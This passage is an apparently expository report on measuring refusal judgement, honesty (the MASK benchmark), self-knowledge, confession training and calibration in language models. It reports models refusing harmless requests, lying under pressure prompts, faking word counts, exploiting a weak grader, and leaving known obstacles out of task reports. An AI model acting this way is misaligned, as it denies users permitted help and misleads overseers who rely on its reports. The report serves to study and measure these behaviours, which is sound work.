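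Suppose model A refuses 90% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 70% and 10%. Both have a d′ of about 1.81, so they are equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Their c values are about −0.38 for A and +0.38 for B, which means A is more cautious. Someone who looked only at the harmful requests would wrongly conclude that A had better judgement.

Which of two models is preferable depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose models A and B receive the same 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A helps with 10 of the harmful requests and needlessly refuses 270 of the others, while B helps with 30 and needlessly refuses 90. Choosing A over B prevents 20 harmful answers but adds 180 needless refusals, so it is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is more than nine times as bad as a needless refusal. Skill at recognising danger cannot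 determine how much worse a harmful answer is.

The best threshold isn't purely a matter of preference, though. The theory gives a formula for the threshold with the lowest total cost:

c = (1/d′) × ln[(harmless requests / harmful requests) × (cost of a needless refusal / cost of a harmful answer)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The costs depend on someone's values, but the ratio of harmless to harmful requests is a fact about the users, and d′ describes the model. If one request in ten is harmful, A's threshold is best when a harmful answer is about 18 times as bad as a needless refusal, and B's is best when it is about 4.5 times as bad. If one request in a hundred were harmful, both models would refuse too readily at those costs. A model may therefore refuse too much because it overestimates how many requests are harmful, which is a factual error rather than excessive caution. Like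 the tendencies discussed earlier, caution has an ideal band, but where the band lies depends on the facts as well as on the tester's values.

### What instructions change

Developers noticed early on that safety training made models refuse harmless requests. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) measured this with 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a running computer program, and 200 similar unsafe ones. It also showed that instructing a model to be safe could make it refuse more questions of both kinds. OR-Bench, another test of needless refusals, followed in 2025.

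Gupta and Tanwisuth have since used signal detection to work out what such instructions change (*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, 2026). They gave each of 13 models the same requests under 72 different system prompts. Some prompts told the model to answer directly, others to refuse anything that might enable harm, or to ask when the user's intention was unclear. Ten of the models received 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests from XSTest and HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

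Sensitivity varied widely between models, from below 1 to about 3 among these ten, but the prompts mostly changed the threshold. All 13 models had a lower threshold when told to refuse harmful requests than when told to answer directly. As prompts went from vague wording to specific rules with a fallback for doubtful cases, the average threshold also fell, from 0.51 to 0.36, while average sensitivity barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. A model with these averages would go from refusing about 75% of harmful requests and 4.6% of harmless ones to refusing about 80% and 5.8%.

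We should expect this pattern if sensitivity is mostly an ability and the threshold is mostly a tendency. A few words from the developer can make a model more or less cautious, but they don't make it much better at recognising danger. Other researchers have found they can switch off almost all of a model's refusals.

The figures for the newest models are much less reliable. Because of the cost, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each. They compared all 13 models on a common set of 28 requests, but only eight of these were harmful, so a single one can change H by 12.5 percentage points. Gemini's d′ of 4.08, the highest, may reflect an easy sample.

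Sensitivity measured in this way isn't purely an ability either, because it is calculated from what models do. A model that recognised every harmful request but didn't let this affect its answers would refuse harmful and harmless requests equally often. Its d′ would be 0, the same as for a model that couldn't tell them apart. Gupta and Tanwisuth also note that they measured how well refusals separate the two kinds of request, not how well models recognise harm. The later section on the inside of the network covers whether models represent harm and refusal separately.

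### Harmful by whose standard?

Whether a request is harmful depends partly on who is judging, whereas a radar operator is either right or wrong about whether there is an aircraft. A question about how to take an illegal drug more safely may look harmful to a police officer and harmless to a nurse who works with addicts, so a model's sensitivity depends on which of them wrote the labels.

Suppose models A and B each receive the same 200 requests, 100 labelled harmful and 100 labelled harmless. The harmless ones include 20 questions about safer drug use, which A refuses and B answers. A stricter tester then relabels those 20 questions as harmful.

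| Model and labels | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original labels | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 1.81 |
| B, original labels | 70 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 1.81 |
| A, stricter labels | 110 of 120 | 10 of 80 | 2.53 |
| B, stricter labels | 70 of 120 | 10 of 80 | 1.36 |

Neither model has changed. A now seems to have much better judgement than the other only because its views about drugs are closer to the stricter tester's.

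Sensitivity may reflect more than agreement with the tester, because a model can be better or worse at applying a given standard, just as a customs officer can be good at enforcing rules he disagrees with. To measure this ability, a tester could write a standard into the prompt, see how accurately the model sorts requests by it, and then repeat the test with a different standard. A model that does well with both has the skill, and the standard it follows when nobody specifies one is a preference. Knowing when to refuse thus involves an ability to sort requests, a view of what counts as harm, and a degree of caution about doubtful cases, and the last two are closer to values.

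One way to avoid the problem of labels is to choose a signal that doesn't depend on anyone's view of harm. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses the same two numbers to score how well models predict their own refusals, so a model is right if it does what it predicted. But this measures self-knowledge, and a model could score perfectly by predicting that it would help with everything and then doing so.

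### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI's experience shows how much a model's refusals depend on where people draw the line. Until 2025, the company trained its models mainly to comply fully or refuse based on the user's apparent intention. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this can go wrong. They asked o3, a model trained this way, for the electrical details needed to set off a small firework charge from 25 metres. The model gave them when the question read like an engineering exercise but refused when the wording hinted more strongly at a wish to set something alight, although the information requested was the same.

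OpenAI replaced this with what it calls safe completions, and used the method in GPT-5. A model trained in this way can answer in full, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest an alternative. During reinforcement learning, each reply gets a score from 0 to 1 for safety, s, and another for helpfulness, h, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

The reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score, so a flat refusal, which is safe but unhelpful, gets little. If it scored 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, its reward would be 0.1. A complete but dangerous answer might score 1 and 0 and get nothing. A general overview that scored 0.6 and 1 would get 0.6, the most of the three. The formula also reflects a choice about how to trade helpfulness against safety. A complete answer with a minor breach of the rules, scoring 1 and 0.7, would get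 0.7 and beat the overview. If OpenAI had squared the safety score, that answer would get 0.49 and lose to the overview.

OpenAI changed its rules about help with wrongdoing. The test used to be whether the user was seeking instructions, and it is now whether the reply would make it materially easier to do harm, so a model may describe in general terms how car thieves work. A model that followed the old rules perfectly would now refuse many requests needlessly. Yuan and colleagues describe intent as "relatively subjective" and say that their automatic classifier sometimes labels a request malicious when it arguably isn't.

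Under the new rules, a model has to judge its own reply as well as the request, so a single threshold no longer describes what it does. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted only outright refusals as refusals, so safe advice in reply to a harmful request was scored as a miss, even if it was the best response available. Their labels for such replies were also less certain. Only one person checked the automatic labels, agreeing with 69% of a sample of 105, and most of the disagreements involved this kind of safe help. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to make a model's refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing its threshold for refusing.

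Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. On requests that could serve good or bad purposes, the version trained on safe completions gave fewer unsafe replies, and its safe replies were slightly more helpful. Helpfulness improved most on malicious requests, where that version offered warnings and alternatives instead of only refusing. GPT-5 improved on o3 by more, although those two models differ in many other ways. Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at learning the method, which makes sense, because a model has to know a lot about explosives to tell which details would help someone misuse them.

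OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, mostly with automatic graders that applied its own rules. As a check, it also asked people to compare replies to 2,000 requests about illegal activities without showing them the rules. These reviewers rated 90% of the replies from the version trained on safe completions as safe, against 87% for the other version. They found the first version's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other's in 30%, with the rest tied. The ratings depend on the reviewers' definition of harm instead of OpenAI's, but OpenAI chose the reviewers for their record on professional office work, and a police officer or a drugs nurse might have judged some replies differently.

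## Is honesty anything more than accuracy?

A statement can be true but dishonest, or false but honest, so checking whether a reply is true is not enough to test whether it is honest. Honesty can look easier to test than refusal judgement because a police officer and a drugs nurse may disagree about whether a reply is harmful but should agree about whether it is true.

Suppose a buyer asks the owner of a house whether the basement floods. If the owner says no and believes it, he is honest, even if the basement floods every spring. If he says no but knows about the flooding, he is lying. If he knows about it but bought the house last month, he might answer that it has never flooded while he has lived there. He believes what he says, but he still misleads the buyer.

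Accuracy means having true beliefs, while honesty in the ordinary sense covers saying what one believes and not misleading people. The test of willing error also separates the two, since someone who deliberately gives a false answer may know the subject perfectly well.

### Why earlier tests mixed them

TruthfulQA (2021) tests models on common misconceptions. If a model claims that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, its score can't show whether it learned the myth as fact or knows it is false and is repeating what people expect to hear.

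*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) notes that TruthfulQA scores first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated misconceptions more often, and then rose in even larger models. The most likely explanation is that models learned the myths first and the corrections later, which has little to do with honesty. Developers nonetheless presented such tests as evidence of honesty. In 2023, for example, Anthropic described its honesty tests as checking whether a model provided accurate and factual information.

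### How MASK works

MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built it from 1,500 scenarios, of which 1,000 are public. They define lying as stating something one believes to be false, with the intention that the listener should believe it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The testers choose a proposition that they can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.)
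2. They ask the model about it neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no propositions they add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.
3. They put the model in a situation that rewards a false answer, using a "pressure prompt" written by a person.
4. Another language model reads each reply and records which version of the proposition it commits to. A program then compares the results.

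For example, a pressure prompt might make the model a government press officer and ask for a statement celebrating the near disappearance of poverty in 2020. The table shows how MASK would score five possible models.

| Answers to neutral questions | Press statement | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% every time | Below 5% | Lie | Accurate |
| Above 5% every time | Above 5% | Honest | Accurate |
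| Above 5% every time | Praises the government, gives no figure | Evasive | Accurate |
| Below 5% every time | Below 5% | Honest | Inaccurate |
| Differ from one attempt to the next | Below 5% | No belief | No belief |

Accuracy depends only on the neutral answers and the facts, while honesty depends only on the neutral answers and the press statement, so a model with false beliefs can get full marks for honesty. The headline honesty score is the share of scenarios in which the model didn't lie, so every row except the first counts in the model's favour.

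### Larger models knew more but lied no less

Ren and colleagues tested 30 widely used models. The share of scenarios in which a model lied ranged from 13.1% for the very small Llama 3.2 1B to 63.0% for Grok 2. For 27 of the models, they compared accuracy and honesty scores with the amount of computation used in training. Accuracy rose with computation (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60).

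The negative correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model with no belief about a question can't lie about it by this definition. Llama 3.2 1B was accurate in only 23% of scenarios. The next table splits the results for five models. Its last column, calculated from the published figures, counts only the scenarios in which a model had a belief and took a definite position.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evasive or no belief | Lies as a share of definite positions |
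|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 15.9% | 15.4% | 68.7% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 23.2% | 49.2% | 27.6% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 36% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 82% |

Llama 3.2 1B has a higher headline score than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 87% to 73%, but it lied in about half the cases where it took a side, compared with about a third for Claude. Larger models lied more in the Qwen2.5 family, but size made little difference in the Llama 3.1 family, where the models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights lied in 56%, 62% and 56% of the cases where they took a side.

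Ren and colleagues did a similar check that excluded scenarios where a model had no belief. The correlation between computation and honesty weakened but stayed negative. It disappeared when they ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once. The safe conclusion is that these models did not become more honest as they grew, and the evidence that they became less honest is weak.

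According to Scale Labs' *MASK*, a page that ranks models on the 500 private scenarios, contributors wrote the pressure prompts to work on seven models, none of them very small. Prompts that had already worked on those models probably exaggerate how often similar models lie, and none of the rates applies to ordinary use.

Honesty did correlate with one other thing that Ren and colleagues measured, which was models' preferences. They asked models to choose between many possible outcomes, some honest, such as returning a lost wallet with all the cash, and some dishonest, such as falsifying a financial report. Models that favoured the honest outcomes more strongly lied less on MASK, with a correlation of about −0.52 when all scenarios were included. A preference for honesty that shows up both in choices about wallets and in press statements is close to what this report calls a value.

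### Does the result still hold?

Some later models do far better, and the highest scores on Scale Labs' ranking are about 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95% with its reasoning mode on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a few months earlier, scored 82% with reasoning on and 72% with it off. But Claude Opus 4, the larger model of Sonnet 4's generation, scored 88%, and capable models from other developers scored much lower, with 56% for an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43% for Mistral Medium 3.

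Models of similar ability can also differ greatly in honesty. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares four models with public weights, which solved between 7 and 11 of 40 professional hacking challenges. Counting only scenarios where a model held a belief, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had an honesty score of 87%, while the other three, judged on their final answers, scored between 45% and 50%. Differences in post-training seem more likely to explain that gap than differences in ability.

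Anthropic's models show that honesty does not always improve with capability. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model 95.4% on the honesty benchmark MASK, against 90.3% for the less capable Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, its most capable model when it came out in September, describes it as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models".

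The best recent models are both more capable and more honest than most of those in the original study, so a sample that included them might not show a negative correlation. None of these sources repeats the comparison across a wide range of 2026 models. They show that developers can produce capable models with high or low honesty scores, and that the next, more capable version of a model may score lower.

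Different tests of honesty can also give conflicting results. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluates models for use by the Dutch government, gives GPT-5 the highest score for factual accuracy, 0.76, and the lowest for honesty, 0.14, compared with 0.43 for the older GPT-4o. The paper suggests that the most capable models trade one quality for the other. Yet *Lies We Can See* (2026), which ran MASK on GPT-5, reports a high honesty score. It is therefore risky to draw general conclusions about GPT-5's honesty from either score.

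### Does a model believe anything?

MASK can measure lying only if models have beliefs to contradict. A sceptic can point out that the neutral question used to elicit those beliefs is itself a prompt. Ren and colleagues ask it after telling the model that it is a helpful assistant, so the reply shows how the model continues a conversation with a helpful assistant. The pressure prompt may ask it to continue one with a press officer. On this view the model produces two characters who say different things, and there is no reason to treat the assistant's answer as the model's real opinion. The model is then no more lying than an actor who plays a truthful doctor one day and a quack the next.

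Ren and colleagues acknowledge the dispute and define belief by consistency. By their definition, a model believes something if it gives the same answer whenever nobody is pressing it to lie, and if its answers to related questions fit that answer. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France should say so, and should also give directions to Paris when a traveller asks how to get to the capital. If a model's answers are inconsistent, they treat it as having no belief instead of guessing which answer is real. They found that larger models pass the consistency checks more often.

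Repeating a question shows that an answer is stable, but a model consistently playing a character would also give stable answers. Better evidence comes from cases where the model reveals the information while lying. Meta found that its model often revealed what it knew in its written reasoning but left it out of its final answer. Ren and colleagues also followed up GPT-4o's replies by asking whether it had lied, in a question meant to release it from its role. Its answers agreed with MASK's labels 83.6% of the time.

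Other researchers raised a model's honesty without teaching it any new facts. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes adjusting the signals inside Llama 3.3 70B as it runs, which raised the model's MASK score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, depending on the method. The model must already have had the information it then stated more often.

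None of this proves that models have beliefs as people do, but a tester needs to show only that a model has information, uses it when nothing is at stake, and says the opposite to someone who will rely on the answer. The sceptic's point about characters is stronger against the other half of the definition, the intention to deceive. Ren and colleagues don't check for this intention in each reply. They rely on realistic scenarios and leave out obvious fiction. A tester could check for it with Harding and Sharadin's test for aim, for example by telling the model that the listener has seen the real figures.

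The labels are also imperfect. When the researchers scored 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic pipeline 86.4% of the time, so a gap of a few points between two models may mean little.

### Dishonest or just obedient?

Most pressure prompts contain instructions, and post-training teaches models to follow them. A model that writes the false press statement might give too little weight to honesty or too much to following instructions.

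People rarely accept obedience as a defence. A press officer who lies on the minister's orders is still a liar, and we learn how much someone values honesty only when they have a reason to lie. But obedience is a better excuse in the MASK scenarios where a user knowingly asks for false material to show to somebody else than in those where the model deceives the person it is talking to. A model that writes the false material is an accomplice, so the question is whether it should have refused, as with any other harmful request.

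There is direct evidence that models lie partly because they follow instructions. When Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest, Llama 2 7B's honesty score rose by 12.2 points and Llama 2 13B's by 8.8. A model that lies out of obedience should become more honest when told to be, though both models still lied in many scenarios.

Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1 better separates the tendency to lie when instructed from the tendency to lie unprompted. The model was less honest under pressure because it more often followed system prompts that asked it to assert things it knew were false, when it judged them to be of little harm. Yet it was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely, without being asked to, that it had finished a task. If a single honesty trait were behind both results, they should have moved in the same direction. To find out which tendency is at work, a tester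 could remove the instruction to lie but keep the reward for lying. Any lies that continue, like the excuses Redwood Research collected from coding agents, can't be explained by obedience.

Either way, the fault lies in what the model tends to do. A third possibility is that the model doesn't notice that the instruction conflicts with what it knows, which could be a lack of ability. Meta found that its model usually answered dishonestly when its reasoning didn't mention the conflict. Excluding scenarios where the model had no belief, a system prompt that told it to look for conflicts and state what it knew raised its honesty by 12 to 13 points. Meta couldn't tell whether the model had been quietly ignoring its knowledge or had never learned to spot such conflicts. The prompt might have helped in either case, because it both told the model how to proceed and ordered it to be honest.

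### The abilities that honesty needs

Not misleading people takes more skill than not lying to them. In the Redwood Research case, the tests still ran the old code. If Claude Opus 4.5 had reported only that all the tests passed, the report would have been true, but the user would have concluded that the new code worked. An agent can prevent this only if it foresees what the user will infer. MASK tests only for false statements, and Ren and colleagues deliberately left out withheld information. GPT-6.2 Astra tended to leave "known obstacles" out of its reports, and a model could do that and still score 100% on MASK.

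The ability to foresee what a listener will think helps a liar as much as an honest speaker. *Lies We Can See* compares 12 models' scores on MASK, an honesty benchmark, with how often they won a game as an imposter who must fool the other players. The researchers expected honest models to win less often, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which scored high on honesty, won about as often as the average model. The paper draws no firm conclusion from so few models. Winning such a game also isn't dishonest, since every player knows that an imposter will lie.

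Honesty about oneself also requires the ability to know one's own state. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models have this ability. It measured how the behaviour of 12 models varied between situations in nine existing tests, including MASK, and asked each model to predict its own pattern. In a test of sycophancy, for example, the situations were academic subjects, and the behaviour was giving up a correct answer when the user objected. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would not do this in any subject, but it did.

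Across all the tests, the correlation between what models said they would do and what they did was 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and averaging the measured behaviour of other models gave 0.53 without asking the model anything. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not detectably better at describing themselves than smaller models. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models describe AI assistants in general, perhaps because they have read a great deal about assistants and training rarely rewards them for tracking their own habits.

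A model that says "I would never lie to a user" may therefore be wrong without lying. But on tests where a high rate is harmful, models estimate their own rate to be about 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general. Ignorance alone wouldn't bias the errors in the models' favor. Blandfort and Pawar can't fully rule out that some models misreport on purpose.

GPT-4o could say whether it had lied when it was judging a single reply that it could still reread. To say how often it lies in general, a model would need a record of its conduct in thousands of other conversations, which it doesn't have. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on such records, the models got better at predicting the recorded behaviour. But the training also changed that behaviour, so a model's predictions partly described its behaviour before the training.

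### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train the easier kind of self-report, in which a model reports on a reply it has just given. OpenAI tested the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession listing the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties. A separate reward depends only on the confession's honesty. Admitting to a shortcut raises that reward and never lowers the reward for the main answer.

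In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It couldn't count reliably, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to make the letter look correct. In its confession it admitted that the first sentence didn't seem to have 12 words and that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording implies that this is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the share of violations it failed to confess must be higher. If the model misbehaved in 40% of cases, it failed to confess 11% of its violations, and if it misbehaved in 10%, it failed to confess 44%.

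Another experiment tested whether the model would also learn to cheat in its confessions. OpenAI graded both the main answers and the confessions with a weak grader that the model could fool. The main answers got worse as the model learned to exploit the grader, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every violation. OpenAI argues that this happened because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a story that will convince a judge. That may not hold for models that are better at inventing stories, and OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

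According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. If so, training had largely supplied the tendency to confess, and the remaining problem was a lack of self-knowledge. But the tendency to confess didn't make the model honest in the rest of its output. It still put false word counts in the letter, which would have misled a user who read only the letter.

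## Is calibration a skill or a habit of speech?

OpenAI's confessions list a model's uncertainties, but someone who reads only the main answer has to guess from its tone how much to trust it. If a model sounds equally sure of everything, its correct answers are less useful because the reader can't tell them from the wrong ones.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. If a model says it is 95% sure of answers that are right only 40% of the time, it may lack the skill to tell that they are doubtful, or it may be able to tell but have picked up a habit of talking confidently.

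### Calibrated but uninformative

Statisticians often score forecasts with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (f − o)²

Here f is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Saying 90% costs 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. If we group the answers by stated confidence, the score splits into three parts:

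Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration error is the average squared gap between the confidence stated for a group of answers and the share of that group that was right. Resolution is the average squared gap between the share right in each group and the share right overall (the base rate, s), so it is high when the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Both averages weight groups by size. Uncertainty is s(1 − s), which doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence.

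Suppose three models give the same 100 answers, of which 60 are right, so uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for each. The last column gives the AUROC, which here measures how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance).

| Model | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
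| B | 90% for 50 answers (45 right), 30% for the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| C | 100% where B says 90%, 70% where B says 30% | 0.085 | 0.09 | 0.235 | 0.81 |

Model A always states the base rate. It is perfectly calibrated, but it tells right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. C has almost the same Brier score as A, but it sorts the answers exactly as well as B does and overstates its confidence. A user could read C's "100%" as 90% and its "70%" as 30%, and would then have a forecaster as good as B. Reinterpreting A's numbers this way would not help, because A gives every answer the same confidence.

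Besides matching its stated confidence to its accuracy, a usefully calibrated model needs an internal signal that separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which looks like a skill. It also has to report that signal faithfully, which looks like a tendency. If it is free to say "I don't know", it also needs a confidence threshold below which it won't answer, and setting that threshold means judging how bad a wrong answer would be.

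### Do models know when they are likely to be wrong?

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested pretrained Anthropic models with between 800 million and 52 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the models gave to the options matched well with how often those options were correct, and the match improved with model size. The researchers also showed models their own answers and asked whether those answers were true. Answers that the largest model rated more likely true than false were correct far more often than its answers overall.

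They then trained models to predict, before proposing any answer, whether they would get a question right. The largest model, trained only on trivia, reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. Without further training it reached 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on writing short programs and 0.61 on completing stories. But it was often poorly calibrated on the new tasks, and mostly underconfident. It could still often tell which questions it would get right, particularly in arithmetic, but the probabilities it gave were wrong, much like model C's.

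A model could make such predictions by knowing which questions are hard for everybody, without knowing anything about itself. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two models of roughly equal ability with different pretraining data. Each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other model's. This small advantage fits Blandfort and Pawar's later finding that models describe AI assistants in general better than they describe themselves.

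### What post-training does to calibration

Pretraining gives a model a reason to be calibrated. If an answer has a chance p of being right and a forecaster states q, the expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

A forecaster's expected penalty is smallest when the stated probability q equals the true probability p, so the forecaster does best by stating the true chance. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. The pretraining rule, which penalises a model more the less probability it gave to the word fragment that came next, is also proper. Training on people's ratings is not proper, because if raters prefer replies that sound sure, the model gains by sounding sure whatever its chance of being right.

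OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), show that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and less so after reinforcement learning. Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same in Anthropic's models, but they largely repaired it with one adjustment. A model gives each option a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing all the scores by 2.5, a number called the temperature, makes the probabilities less extreme. With two options, 99% becomes 86% and 90% becomes 71%. The same temperature worked on three different tests. Dividing every score by the same number adds no information about which answers are right, so post-training must have distorted the probabilities while leaving most of the information behind them intact. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement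 learning might do damage that this adjustment wouldn't repair.

More recent models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared pretrained and post-trained versions of six models with public weights, on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. Three of the six models were:

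| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, pretrained | Calibration error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 | 42.1 |

Across all six models, accuracy rose by just under 5 points and calibration error by 15.8. Only 2.7 points of the increase in calibration error came from the chat format, which lays out text as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and the rest came from the training itself. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the effect ranged from 5 points to 36, so it is hard to say how large it would be in the newest commercial models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, a position paper from September 2026, argues that standard training will keep harming calibration until developers measure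 it.

Calibration seems to depend more on how a model is trained than on whether it receives further training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The pretrained version and a version fine-tuned on example replies, both trained with proper scoring rules, were better calibrated than a version that had also learned from comparisons between better and worse replies.

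### From the signal to the stated number

A user normally sees words and not probabilities, so the model also has to put its confidence into words. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied how three small models internally represent their chance of being right and the confidence they state. They had a model answer each question 50 times to find its real success rate, and fitted a simple formula that predicted this rate from the network's internal activity. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the predicted and real rates was 0.80, although nobody had asked the model about its confidence. A second formula, which predicted the confidence the model would state, had almost nothing in common with the first. When Miao and Ungar adjusted the internal activity so that the stated confidence followed the predicted success rate, calibration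 improved by a factor of four to seven.

Such a gap could be a habit of sounding sure, as several findings suggest. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed post-trained models a question with a proposed answer, labeled as either the model's own or the user's. Models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked, though Llama 3.1 70B's confidence hardly changed when it had to state it in words or as a percentage. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) found that models that were overconfident when asked for a single number were much better calibrated when asked to spread probability over several possible answers. If a change of wording is enough to improve the reported confidence, the model had information that its original report left out.

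The habit can also be hard to change. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models state confidence within a narrow range. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes does, so a model that almost always says 95% rarely has the chance to be rewarded for saying 40%. The paper recommends fine-tuning the model on more varied numbers before reinforcement learning. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after calibration training, most of a model's errors carried low confidence, and its reasoning was no less accurate. It interprets the training as sharpening a signal the pretrained model already had.

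But sounding sure can't be the whole explanation, because pretrained models also state poor confidence numbers, and they haven't been trained to please raters. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the pretrained Gemma 3 27B whether proposed answers were true and read off its probabilities, its calibration error was 4 points, but when they asked it for a percentage instead, the error was 52 points. The model's probabilities held the information, but it had apparently never learned to turn them into a percentage, so it lacked a skill.

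### How sure is sure enough?

Kalai and colleagues explain why a model might answer even when its confidence is low. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew the date, and got a different wrong date on each of three attempts. The inconsistent answers showed that the model was uncertain, but none of them was "I don't know".

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 questions out of 100. One responds "I don't know" to the remaining 30, while the other guesses and gets 6 of them right, so it scores 76 against the first model's 70. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

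They propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a target of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), so the average score for answering is

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

A model that is 60% confident should abstain, because answering would score −0.6 on average. At 80% confidence it should answer, because the average score is +0.2. The break-even point is 75%. Under this rule, the model that admitted ignorance still scores 70, while the guesser scores 76 − (24 × 3) = 4.

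The proof that guessing never scores worse than abstaining assumes a test-taker who wants the highest score. It explains why models guess only if training rewards them the way tests do. That is likely when developers compete on benchmark results, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rule equivalent to their confidence target, with every score multiplied by 1 − t, and points out that the rule gives a model an incentive to abstain but doesn't ensure that it knows its chance of being right.

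Models appear to use their own confidence thresholds when deciding whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. GPT-4o was about equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 77%. That figure partly reflects the instructions, which told models that it was "better to be safe than sorry" and that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them did. But under the same instructions, the four models' abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82%.

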